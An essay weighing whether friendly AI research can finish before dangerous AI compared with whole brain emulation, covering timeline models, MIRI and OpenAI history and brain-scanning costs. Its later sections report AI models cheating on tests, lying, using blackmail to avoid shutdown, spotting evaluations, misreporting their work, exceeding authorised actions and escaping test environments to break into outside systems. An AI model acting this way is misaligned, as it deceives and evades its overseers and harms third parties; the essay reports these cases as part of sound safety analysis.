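# Can friendly AI research finish in time, compared with whole brain emulation?

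## What is being compared, and what would "in time" mean?

Friendly AI is an artificial intelligence, possibly far smarter than any person, whose goals reliably lead it to act for human good. The term dates from the early 2000s, and much of the early work came from the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its researchers wanted a theory of how to build friendly AI before anyone built a powerful AI without such a theory. Today's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, is broader and relies much more on experiment. Whole brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to think and behave as its owner would. One running copy is called an emulation. Around 2010, people who worried about the risks of AI began to argue over which of the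 two offered the better hope, and whether either could arrive soon enough to matter.

We need two more terms to describe the danger that both are supposed to avert. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Many writers expect the first to lead to the second, because designing AI is intellectual work. A machine that designs AI as well as its makers do could improve its own design, and the improved version could do so again. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, reviewed the case for this sequence and argued that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. They also held that an intelligence explosion of this kind could destroy everything people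 value if nobody controlled it, and that a controlled one would do enormous good. Friendly AI research aims to bring about a controlled one.

### Why a copied brain might be safer than a designed AI

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the basic procedure as scanning a brain, loading the result into a computer and then enhancing the processes that run there. Much of the appeal is that copying might stand in for understanding. As LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* reports, some people see it as an easy way to make intelligent computers, since it would need only faster processors and finer scans. On that view nobody has to discover what intelligence is. (Whether a team could really copy a brain without knowing which of its processes matter is a separate and harder matter.)

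The first safety argument for emulation is that a faithful copy of a decent person would have that person's values, whereas nobody knows how to write human values down in a form a machine could pursue. That is roughly why Salamon and Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, called emulations a "relatively known quantity", though they saw emulation as a step towards AGI rather than a stable end state. *Whole brain emulation*, a short profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that draws on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives two more reasons. People have a lot of experience understanding human minds, so they might notice an emulation going wrong where they would miss the same problem in an unfamiliar design. Researchers will also very likely emulate simple animals, such as the roundworm *C. elegans*, before they emulate a human,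 which should give warning that human emulation is coming.

Another argument was based on how each technology fails. The builders of a new AI can trade safety for speed at every stage, since an unsafe design may still work very well. Emulation leaves less room for this trade, because a copy good enough to do a person's job has probably reproduced most of that person's motives too. If so, governments could prepare for emulations by setting up laws and institutions beforehand, whereas safe AI requires control over the design process. The brain's tangled structure might also help by making it hard for an emulation to improve itself quickly.

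How far this holds depends on how small errors in an emulation would affect the person copied. Large errors would presumably ruin both skill and character. A subtle error might leave someone's mathematical ability intact but blunt their sympathy for other people, and customers for emulated labour would have no immediate reason to notice the change.

Even a perfect copy of a person could abuse power, as people often do. 80,000 Hours says that humans can be selfish and cruel, and that human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment. Enhancement makes this worse, because the evidence that a person is trustworthy comes from her life with an ordinary brain and becomes less relevant as she alters that brain. Competition is also a worry, because emulations that change themselves to gather resources or multiply faster would come to outnumber those that keep their original values.

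Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examined one version of that pressure. Emulations could replace human labour in almost every part of the economy, and anyone with the hardware could copy them cheaply. Shulman argued that selection would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought that their capacity and internal unity could raise the risk of their overriding human values. The same unity could also help solve global coordination problems, such as restraining a race to build dangerous AI. Cheap copying could therefore increase or reduce the danger, and which effect is stronger depends a good deal on who controls the first copies.

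The objection most relevant to timing is that emulation may leave the original problem unsolved. Emulations might be less intelligent than other forms of AI, and somebody might develop those anyway. The world would then have to survive two dangerous transitions, as 80,000 Hours puts it, and the total risk could be higher than if emulation had never arrived. A defender of emulation therefore has to explain what happens after the first emulation is running, and how long that takes.

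### The four durations

Whether friendly AI research can finish "in time" depends on four spans of time. The first three run from today.

- $F$ is the time until somebody has a friendly AI that they can actually use. A proof on paper is not enough.
- $E$ is the time until the first human emulation runs.
- $D$ is the time until somebody builds a superintelligent AI by any other route without knowing how to make it safe. This is the deadline.
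- $G$ is the gap from the first emulation to superintelligence, whoever or whatever brings it about.

The direct route is simple to state. People work on friendly AI at the ordinary human pace, and they succeed if $F < D$.

The emulation route has two hurdles. The emulation has to arrive before the deadline, so $E < D$. After that, someone still has to finish whatever is left of the friendly AI problem, and has to do it within $G$. Suppose that research on friendly AI carries on at the ordinary pace until the first emulation runs. At that moment $F - E$ years of work remain. If emulated researchers get through it $s$ times as fast as people would, it takes them $(F - E)/s$ years by the calendar, and the route succeeds when

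$$E < D \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{F - E}{s} < G.$$

In an invented example, friendly AI is 60 years away, the deadline is 50 years away and the first emulation is 40 years away. The direct route misses the deadline by ten years. On the emulation route, 20 years of work remain when the first emulation runs. A tenfold speed-up cuts that to two years, so this route succeeds if superintelligence arrives more than two years after the first emulation. If the deadline is 35 years away instead, it passes before the first emulation runs, so no speed-up can help.

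The speed-up $s$ should measure how much sooner the whole project would finish, which may be much less than the number of copies suggests. Copying emulations would give a project as many researchers as its computers could run. But some research steps must be done in order, and extra researchers wouldn't shorten that sequence, although running each emulation faster would.

A worse difficulty is that $G$ is not fixed. Whatever speeds up emulated safety researchers also speeds up emulated AI builders. In the example, the dangerous AI is still ten years off when the first emulation runs. If its builders also work ten times as fast, they need one year while the safety researchers need two, so the emulation route fails just as the direct route did. Whenever emulation speeds up both sides by the same factor, $G$ becomes $(D - E)/s$, the factor cancels, and the second condition turns back into $F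 < D$.

So emulation would let friendly AI research finish in time only if it favoured the safety side. With these numbers, safety researchers would need more than twice the speed-up that the builders of dangerous AI get. They might have it if the right people got the technology first and kept it to themselves for a while. The other possibility is to increase $G$, which would replace part of the technical problem with a political one. A single authority, run by emulations or with their help, might hold back AI development everywhere. Some participants in the debate imagined it then spending an immense amount of subjective time (time as the emulations would experience it) on getting friendly AI right.

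Nobody knows any of the four numbers, and each is better treated as a probability distribution than as a date. They are also correlated. Faster computers and better neuroscience bring emulation closer, but they may also bring AI closer, including brain-inspired AI, which borrows principles from the brain without copying any particular person's brain.

### How the comparison arose

After one of the Singularity Summits, a series of conferences organised by the Singularity Institute, a smaller group stayed for a workshop. One participant later recalled that almost everyone there, including the friendly AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, hoped that emulations would come before AGI. The exceptions were people actively building AGI who were not working on friendliness. In another recollection of the post-Summit workshops, the hope was unanimous but did not become a plan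 because nobody could see how to get faithful emulations without first getting dangerous AI from the same neuroscience. These are informal memories of what a small, self-selected group hoped for, and are not evidence about what was likely to happen.

In March 2010 a short online essay turned the hope into a recommendation to pursue emulation first, as a hedge against the failure of friendly AI research. Its premise was that friendly AI could be much harder to build than unfriendly AI, which might need only hardware fast enough to evolve an intelligence by brute force. But humanity already has plenty of reasonably stable and sane minds, and emulation would only have to speed them up.

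The essay then compared two worlds. In one, the best scientists believe they have made a friendly AI, test it as well as they can and connect it to the internet. In the other, a thousand engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and business people become emulations. People could survive more of the possible failures in the second world, because if some of the thousand turn out badly, the others can stop them. The essay recommended emulation even if it were no easier than making an AI that its builders merely believed to be friendly. It also expected emulations to improve themselves more slowly than a purpose-built AI, which would leave more opportunity to stop the process.

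The thousand are a weaker safeguard than they seem because they check one another only while they remain roughly equal. The first to obtain more hardware could run faster or make more copies than the rest.

### Three questions that ran together

Some replies to the essay said that engineered AI would arrive long before emulation, so money spent on emulation was wasted. Others said that power corrupts, and that uploading people would not change this. One reply accepted much of the safety case but still preferred to fund friendly AI, because quite a few people already worked towards emulation and hardly anyone worked on friendliness. These replies answer different questions: which technology is likelier to come first, which is safer if it does, and which gains more from extra effort. Someone can consistently think that emulation is safer, that it will probably arrive second, and that it should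 not get more money.

A little arithmetic keeps the questions apart. Let $p$ be the chance that emulation comes before superintelligent AI of any other kind. Let $g_E$ be the chance of a good outcome if emulation comes first, and $g_A$ the chance if it does not. The overall chance of a good outcome is

$$P = p\,g_E + (1 - p)\,g_A.$$

The value $p$ concerns which comes first, and comparing $g_E$ with $g_A$ tells us which is safer. The value of extra effort depends on how much a given amount of work changes each of these three quantities, and on the values of the other two.

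Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 10%, $g_E$ is 60% and $g_A$ is 20%. Emulation is then three times as safe, and $P$ is 24%. Raising $p$ by one percentage point adds 0.4 points to $P$. Friendly AI research aims to raise $g_A$, and each point added to $g_A$ adds 0.9 points to $P$. Friendly AI research is therefore the better use of money here, unless the same money raises $p$ more than 2.25 times as much as it raises $g_A$. It may also raise $g_E$, because emulated researchers would inherit the results and have less left to do.

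By early 2010, researchers at the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute broadly agreed that it would probably be better for emulation to come first, though they allowed that further analysis might overturn this judgement. They were much less sure that speeding up emulation was the best use of effort, partly because some work cannot be rushed at the end. The theory behind safe AI might need decades of thought, in which case work on it should start early. The same could be true of institutions for governing emulations, if those depend on political influence that is slow to acquire.

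Another reason concerned how much warning people would have. Advance warning counts in favour of emulation's safety but against spending on it. If people can see emulation coming, many will prepare without prompting from those who worry about the distant future. An AI that arrives with little notice would get less of this preparation, so early work by the few who do worry may achieve more.

80,000 Hours is similarly cautious. It holds that work on emulation could be extremely valuable for someone pessimistic about the risks from other forms of AI, if the work makes emulation substantially more likely to arrive first. It is unsure whether accelerating the technology would be good overall, and knew of nobody working full time on that question.

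## How long would it take to learn how to build a friendly AI?

Estimates of $F$, the time until somebody has a friendly AI they can use, range from four years to never. Some of that spread comes from disagreement about how hard the problem is, and a good deal of it comes from people meaning different things by "solving" it.

### What a usable friendly AI requires

Yudkowsky (2001) set the original target in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and meant it to hold for every AI able to make real-world plans, including systems far beyond the human level. This rules out designs that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because they would work for a while and then fail as the AI improved. Yudkowsky also thought it imprudent to assume that anyone could restrain the AI by force. And since no programmer can list the right action for every situation, the AI has to work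 out the friendly action for itself.

By about 2013, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had turned this into a set of technical problems. One was goal stability under self-modification. An AI that rewrites its own program needs some reason to trust that the new version will keep the old goals. If it requires a mathematical proof, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb presents an obstacle. The theorem implies that a consistent formal system able to do arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI reasoning inside such a system therefore can't, in general, prove that a successor that reasons in the same way can be trusted.

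Decision theory was another problem. To choose well, an AI must work out what would happen if it took actions it won't in fact take, and it must cope with uncertainty about mathematical facts it hasn't had time to compute. Nobody can write human values down in full, so MIRI's researchers also hoped to describe a process by which an AI could find out what people would want after careful reflection, an approach they called indirect normativity.

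Yudkowsky has since said he would accept far less than a proof that the finished AI is safe, though critics often read that list as demanding one. In a passage that a reader quoted in the comments on Nate Soares's essay *A note about differential technological development*, he wrote that he would accept a powerful AI that could carry out some decisive feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Another participant in that discussion added that nobody expects to deduce "this system is aligned" as a theorem. The hope was that theory would explain why a method works, so that builders could judge whether it would keep working in an AI much smarter than any they had tested.

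Many researchers at AI companies take a different approach. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) described aligning superintelligence as fundamentally a machine learning problem. On this view, a usable result is a set of training methods and tests showing that they work on the systems people are building. A theory of minds would be helpful but isn't required. People who disagree about whether that theory is needed may give very different dates, even if they agree on how fast each kind of work goes.

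### Muehlhauser's 50 to 150 years

The best-known explicit estimate came from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time. In about 2013 he wrote that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could probably work out friendly AI in 50 to 150 years, if they were trying to solve the right problems and were not in a race against the strictly easier problem of building an unfriendly AI.

Muehlhauser offered the range as a quick sketch, gave no derivation, and warned that colleagues, including Yudkowsky, disagreed with parts of the piece. The range is therefore weak evidence of how long the work would take. Still, he led the organisation most committed to the direct route, and he thought it would probably take at least two generations, even under favourable conditions.

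Counting from 2013, the range runs from 2063 to 2163, but only if people had started on the right problems that year. If they spend twenty years on the wrong ones, the dates slip by about twenty years, and they may not find out until late. The estimate also assumes that there is no race. It covers only $F$, which could still be longer than the deadline, $D$. One reader replied that AGI was only about a decade away if somebody funded it properly, in which case a theory due in 50 years or more was the wrong thing to work on. Muehlhauser was pessimistic about the race and leaned, with regret, towards the view that slower economic growth would improve humanity's chances.

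He also expected that if ordinary clever people failed, the cause would be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he doubted that either rises reliably with IQ beyond about 140. He was responding to a more pessimistic argument.

### Is the problem beyond unaided humans?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often about these questions, argued in 2011 that there must be some level of intelligence below which the chance of building a friendly AI is negligible. Humans seem, at best, barely smart enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, he reasoned, and it would be a surprising coincidence if friendly AI required exactly the same level. Dai concluded that present-day humans would probably fail even with unlimited money, and would run a high risk of building an unfriendly AI by trying. He preferred to produce more capable researchers first, either biologically or through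 emulation.

A little notation shows where the weight falls. Let $u$ be the least ability that suffices to build a superintelligent AI of any kind, $f$ the least that suffices for a friendly one, and $h$ the ability of the best human teams. A friendly AI is still an AI, so $f \ge u$. People can build it only if $f \le h$, which is the same as

$$f - u \le h - u.$$

The left side is the extra difficulty of making the AI friendly, and the right side is humanity's margin, the amount by which human ability exceeds what building an unfriendly AI requires. Dai's conclusion follows if the margin is tiny and the extra difficulty is not. His argument depends almost entirely on his impression that the margin is tiny.

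That impression has held up poorly. MIRI's staff reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind the first versions of ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of them had expected, and that dangerous AGI now seemed possible with few or no further advances in algorithms. If AGI can be built mostly through larger computers and a lot of trial and error, then $u$ is lower than Dai supposed and the margin is wider. This removes his reason for placing $f$ above $h$, though it doesn't show that $f$ is below $h$. It also makes finishing in time harder, because an AI that takes less ingenuity to build will probably arrive sooner.

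Treating $f$ as fixed is also a problem because the ability that a task requires falls as knowledge builds up. A good student who has learned calculus can solve problems that defeated the best mathematicians of 1600, even if she is no cleverer than they were. If friendly AI is like that, the intelligence threshold only determines how long the preparatory work takes, and Muehlhauser's range could be right. Dai's "never" holds only if the task requires some ability that accumulated knowledge can't replace. Philosophical judgement is the obvious candidate, given how little philosophers have settled over a much longer period.

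I think the most defensible part of Dai's case is his prediction that the risk of accidentally building an unfriendly AI would rise and then fall as the builders' ability increases. People of low ability can't build anything dangerous and people of very high ability get it right, but those in between can build a superintelligence without being able to tell whether it is friendly. A reader of Muehlhauser's piece made much the same point by asking how often a team that believes it has succeeded would be correct. A team can test whether an AI is powerful by watching what it does, but friendliness is harder to check because an unfriendly AI might behave well while anyone is watching. A team could therefore be clever enough to find the right design and still be unable to distinguish it from several wrong ones.

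### Serial time

Suppose that people are capable of solving the problem. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, argued that having more people work on it would speed up only part of the work. The rest takes serial time, because its steps have to follow one another.

He gave a toy model. Aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can work on side by side. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of the four in less than 25 years, however much help they have. With $N$ researchers, all of them competent and working on the right things, the project takes

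$$F = \max\left(25,\ \frac{1000}{N}\right) \text{ years.}$$

Twenty researchers would need 50 years and forty would need 25, but four thousand would also need 25 because some of the work can't be divided. Soares observed that if AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 researcher-years of the divisible work.

People whose research makes AI more capable sometimes defend it as a net benefit because it advances alignment even more. Soares used the model to reply that they were usually completing divisible work while reducing the time left for serial work. Studying the behaviour and inner workings of an existing AI is divisible, because many people can make observations at once. Finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is much less so. He compared it to Einstein's development of general relativity, and to cases in which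 a field grows up around slightly wrong ideas until a younger generation, trained in the old framework, finds a better one. If alignment needs three such rounds, a five-year crash programme will fail, no matter how many talented people join it.

Readers objected that Soares had taken his examples from mathematics and theoretical physics, which are unusually serial, and that engineering is easier to divide, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem. Engineers can work in large numbers once somebody has specified what to build, but nobody has done that for alignment. A harder objection to answer is that an informal craft of alignment, well short of a full theory, might be good enough for AI systems around the human level, which could then help with the next ones. In that case the long serial pieces might not be necessary, or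 at least humans might not have to do them.

The length of the serial pieces is also uncertain. Commenting on MIRI's strategy in 2024, one researcher thought it possible that people could solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because conceptual progress can come quickly. The researcher's examples were Newton, Darwin and Einstein, who are not very good examples of speed. Darwin had the main idea of natural selection some twenty years before he published *On the Origin of Species*. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first thoughts on gravity to general relativity, though that is still much less than 25 years.

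The same researcher said that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried to form an original line of attack on alignment, and that many of them had similar intellectual backgrounds. Their lack of success is weak evidence that the problem is out of reach. More people could also help in a way that Soares's toy model leaves out, since in the model every piece of research succeeds. Suppose any one attempt at a 25-year piece has a 10% chance of success. With one attempt at each of the four pieces, the chance that all four succeed is one in 10,000. With twenty independent attempts at each, it is about 60%. The eighty researchers would take just as long as four, but they would be far more likely to succeed.

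So more money can improve the chance of success even where it can't bring the date forward. The attempts have to be independent, though, because twenty students of the same teacher may all make the same mistake. They also have to start early, because no amount of spending can complete 25 years of work with only a decade left. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, discusses the same limit for research by AI systems, which might partly avoid it if each system's judgement also improved quickly.

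### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, check that it was trustworthy, and have it do much of the remaining work.

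In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked Leike where the four years came from. Leike said that he and his colleagues wanted an ambitious goal that felt achievable and would still be useful if AI progressed very fast. They chose the date largely by looking at $D$, rather than by estimating how long the work would take. Leike called the problem vague and confusing, and said that experts disagreed about which directions were most promising.

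Leike did work backwards from the deadline. By mid-2025 the team should have a good idea of which techniques would make the automated researcher trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering. By mid-2026 it should have mostly finished that researcher, and it would spend the last year solving the rest with the researcher's help. This left about two years for all the open research questions, which is startlingly different from Muehlhauser's figure. Leike added that if AI models improved more slowly than expected, the project would take longer but the problem would also be less urgent. On this plan, $F$ and $D$ move together, and friendly AI can't arrive long before the dangerous kind becomes possible.

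The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and reassigned its roughly 25 members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told him it never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had prevented its more ambitious work.

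We can learn little from this history about whether four years was long enough, because nobody tested it. It is more useful for judging researchers' estimates, which usually assume that a competent group does the work with proper support. OpenAI had publicly promised that support for a problem it described as a possible cause of human extinction, and the people doing the work say they did not get it. A realistic value of $F$ has to allow for the possibility that promised support doesn't arrive.

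### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had meanwhile lost confidence in the direct route. By the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the new programme of alignment research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI would continue some research, but its priorities were now to persuade governments to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans and to explain the danger to the public. In April MIRI wrote in its newsletter that it hoped for a halt lasting "a very long time". By December MIRI (2024) considered a catastrophe on the scale of extinction extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

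This change is partly evidence that friendly AI had turned out harder than Muehlhauser thought. Bourgon said that most alignment research avoided the core difficulties or assumed them away, and if that's true, then by Muehlhauser's terms the work had barely begun. But much of the change concerned the deadline. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Someone who still thought the problem needed 50 to 150 years would conclude that research alone couldn't finish in time, without having become any more pessimistic about the research.

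Yudkowsky and Soares had also reached a conclusion close to Dai's. According to a note in the same update, both believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for instance by uploading, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans. Others at MIRI were more hopeful. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed with the shift itself and argued that MIRI could contribute most through research in the medium and long term.

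A reader of the update worried that if MIRI told everyone that alignment was very hard and the next few years brought apparent progress, whether genuine or not, people might stop listening to its other warnings. Apparent progress did come in 2025.

### The hopeful evidence, and its limits

Leike had by then moved to Anthropic, another AI company. In January 2026 he described how worried he had been a year earlier. Companies were increasingly relying on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to do what earns a reward, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied, or used blackmail in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) argued that researchers had since shown they could manage such problems.

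His main evidence was automated auditing. One AI model puts the model under test into a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown it could prevent by harming people, to draw out bad behaviour. Another model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the company's models from that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. A modest amount of additional training had nearly eliminated one family of failures, including the blackmail.

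Leike took seriously the possibility that models had learned to recognise tests and behave well only during them. His colleagues had found training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice when it was being evaluated. When they removed this data, the model noticed less often and behaved better. They concluded that such awareness explained only a small part of the improvement. Leike could not say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

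Other researchers had become more hopeful too. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* described Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work, and David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. One reason, which bears directly on MIRI's old list, is that models trained on huge amounts of human writing absorb a good understanding of human values, so telling an AI what people care about has turned out easier than many expected. Getting it to act on that understanding is a separate task, because a model can know that lying is wrong and still lie.

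Leike, one of the laboratory researchers, wrote that people were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what present models produce. He said the harder problem of overseeing systems whose actions people can't follow was unsolved. Anthropic had devoted much of a year's oversight research to tasks where success is a matter of judgement, and had made little progress. Leike remained optimistic because he thought humans need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves.

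His colleague Evan Hubinger was more guarded a couple of months earlier. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned", but thought that researchers had met only the easy versions of alignment problems. Misaligned models have so far been easy to catch, often because they write their bad intentions into their visible reasoning. He was most worried about training AI to pursue goals over long periods in the real world, as an AI running a company would. Such training rewards gathering resources and influence, and a model with its own long-term goals would have a motive to fake good behaviour so that nobody changed those goals. In early 2024 he had given this a 20 to 25% chance of being a catastrophic problem, and nearly two years later he said that companies had still not done enough of this training to find out whether it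 was one.

Hubinger used a scale of difficulty from another colleague, Chris Olah, which runs from the steam engine through the Apollo programme to P versus NP, an unsolved problem about the limits of computation. If alignment only means training away bad behaviour that people can easily detect, it is about as hard as building the steam engine. Hubinger thought it could well be as hard as Apollo, and that nothing seen so far ruled this out. The scale doesn't convert neatly into years. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the first landing, but its engineers knew what a successful landing would look like, and hundreds of thousands of people worked on it.

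In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's alignment, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explained that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks where earlier ones gave up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles.

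I find the episode more discouraging than hopeful, even though the tests caught the fault before release and OpenAI could try again, which is the process of trial and correction that Leike relies on. The audits of 2025 had shown each generation of models improving on the last, but this newer and more capable model was worse, and OpenAI still had to investigate why. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company intends to keep the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward better conduct, which may fix the fault or may only teach the model to hide it better.

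Before the tests, OpenAI's agents had also escaped their testing environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of Australia's public health insurance scheme, among others. OpenAI had already written that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. All this shows that researchers still have trouble with even the easy version of the problem, with less than a year left of OpenAI's original four-year schedule. It doesn't refute Leike, whose figures mostly concern another company's models and who never claimed that the work was finished.

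### Why none of these estimates is an engineering forecast

An engineer forecasting when a bridge will be finished starts with a list of parts. She knows roughly how long each part takes, which ones have to wait for others, and what inspection the bridge must pass. She may still be wrong by years, but other engineers can check her reasoning and point out mistakes.

Researchers have no such list for friendly AI. Hubinger lists nine things that the hard part of alignment needs, including ways to read a model's internal workings, deliberately creating misaligned models to study, training models to report their intentions honestly, and a science for predicting how a model will behave in situations unlike its training. Hardly any of these appear among MIRI's 2013 problems, and Hubinger does not mention decision theory or proofs about self-modification. The two lists can't both be complete, and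 someone making steady progress on one may have barely begun by the standards of the other.

There is no agreed test of completion either. OpenAI came closest to proposing one when it said that a solution must include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. That's a sensible requirement, but it makes the finishing date depend on when a divided community agrees. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, predicts that current plans will probably leave it unclear whether the problem is solved. Leike's automated audits are the best measure he knows of, but he calls them very imperfect. They also depend on people recognising bad behaviour when they see it, which would be difficult with a superintelligence.

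Leike told Filan that he most feared a situation where a company could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing a capable system that is probably aligned. A few experts are still worried, so the company waits a week, and then another. The experts run more tests, which are inconclusive, and ask for more time.

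## What still has to be achieved before a human brain can be emulated?

Whole brain emulation has something closer to a list of requirements than friendly AI does. Researchers must scan one person's brain in enough detail to show how its neurons connect. They must also know the rules by which neurons respond to input and change over time, because a computer needs those rules to run the brain map. The search for these rules is called functionalization. Finally, they need a computer that can run the emulation.

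*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest recent survey of the field. It covers research on worms, fish larvae, flies, mice and humans, and estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulating brains. In 2026 a memo on an online forum used its figures to examine whether emulation could matter for the arrival of advanced AI. The forum did not require review, and the memo's author relied heavily on an AI model for the writing and the rough calculations, so the memo's numbers need checking against the survey.

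Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as something that produces the right outputs by any means, and an emulation as something that produces them through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary may imitate the writer well, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

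In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of their survey, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) require a minimal emulation to have an accurate wiring diagram, nearly all the neurons, a variety of cell types, and timing fine enough to follow individual neural impulses. They don't require the ability to learn, so a model could meet their standard without being able to remember today's conversation tomorrow.

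### Scanning one brain

Neurons pass signals to one another at synapses, across gaps 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres across. To follow them reliably, researchers want images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across. No method comes near this resolution in a living human brain. Magnetic resonance imaging is thousands of times too coarse, and light microscopes can see only about a millimetre into the tissue. Technicians therefore have to preserve the brain chemically, remove it and cut it up, so they can scan it only once.

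The established method is electron microscopy. The fastest machines sweep 91 electron beams at once over slices a few tens of nanometres thick. Allowing for stoppages and changes of sample, Zanichelli and colleagues put their effective speed at 100 to 200 million voxels per second. A mouse brain of 500 mm³ contains $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels of 10 nanometres, so at the higher speed one microscope would need

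$$\frac{5 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{8} \text{ per second}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9} \text{ seconds} \approx 80 \text{ years.}$$

Twenty microscopes would take four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain, at about 1,200 cm³, is 2,400 times larger, so by the memo's estimate it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years.

The arithmetic is correct and the inputs match the survey, except that the memo describes the mouse scan as having taken four years. That scan is a projection, and the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is still one cubic millimetre. The result of 190,000 microscope-years is also optimistic, at the bottom of a range that spans a factor of about three. At the lower speed of 100 million voxels per second, it doubles to 380,000. Elsewhere, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes, or 200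 to 250 microscope-years instead of 80, which scales up to 480,000 to 600,000 for a human brain. They also cite an estimate of 30,000 microscopes working for ten years, or 300,000 microscope-years.

The cost is less certain still. The memo's estimate of around $100 billion for a human scan is based on machines that cost between half a million and ten million dollars each, plus about the same again for several years' maintenance. But Zanichelli and colleagues also report running costs of $1,000 to $5,000 an hour. Even at the lower rate, 190,000 years of continuous work would cost about $1.7 trillion. Hourly costs should be lower in a factory with thousands of identical machines than in the few specialised laboratories that have them now, but they would have to be far lower to bring the total down to $100 billion.

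Expansion microscopy avoids the need for such machines by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a piece of brain in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, often to 16 times its original width or more. An ordinary light microscope can then show details that were too small to see before. The most advanced version, LICONN, resolves about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth. Its developers imaged roughly 0.001 mm³ of mouse cortex in six and a half hours. At that pace, one microscope would image about 1.3 mm³ a year, so a human brain would take some 900,000 microscope-years.

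That is slower than electron microscopy, but the microscopes are much simpler and cheaper, and faster ones exist. One of these, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels per second, compared with LICONN's 17 million, and costs $175,000 to $250,000. If ExA-SPIM microscopes could image tissue prepared in LICONN's way at full speed, about 16,000 of them could scan a human brain in a year. They would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion in total.

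This low estimate is best read as a target for engineers, because it depends on combining fast optics with LICONN-like samples, which nobody has yet done. ExA-SPIM reached its speed while resolving details of 250 nanometres at best, more than ten times too coarse to trace every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the combination the clear path to larger volumes, but they warn that nobody has tried tissue expansion on anything close to the scale of a human brain, and that uneven swelling and differences between batches remain unsolved.

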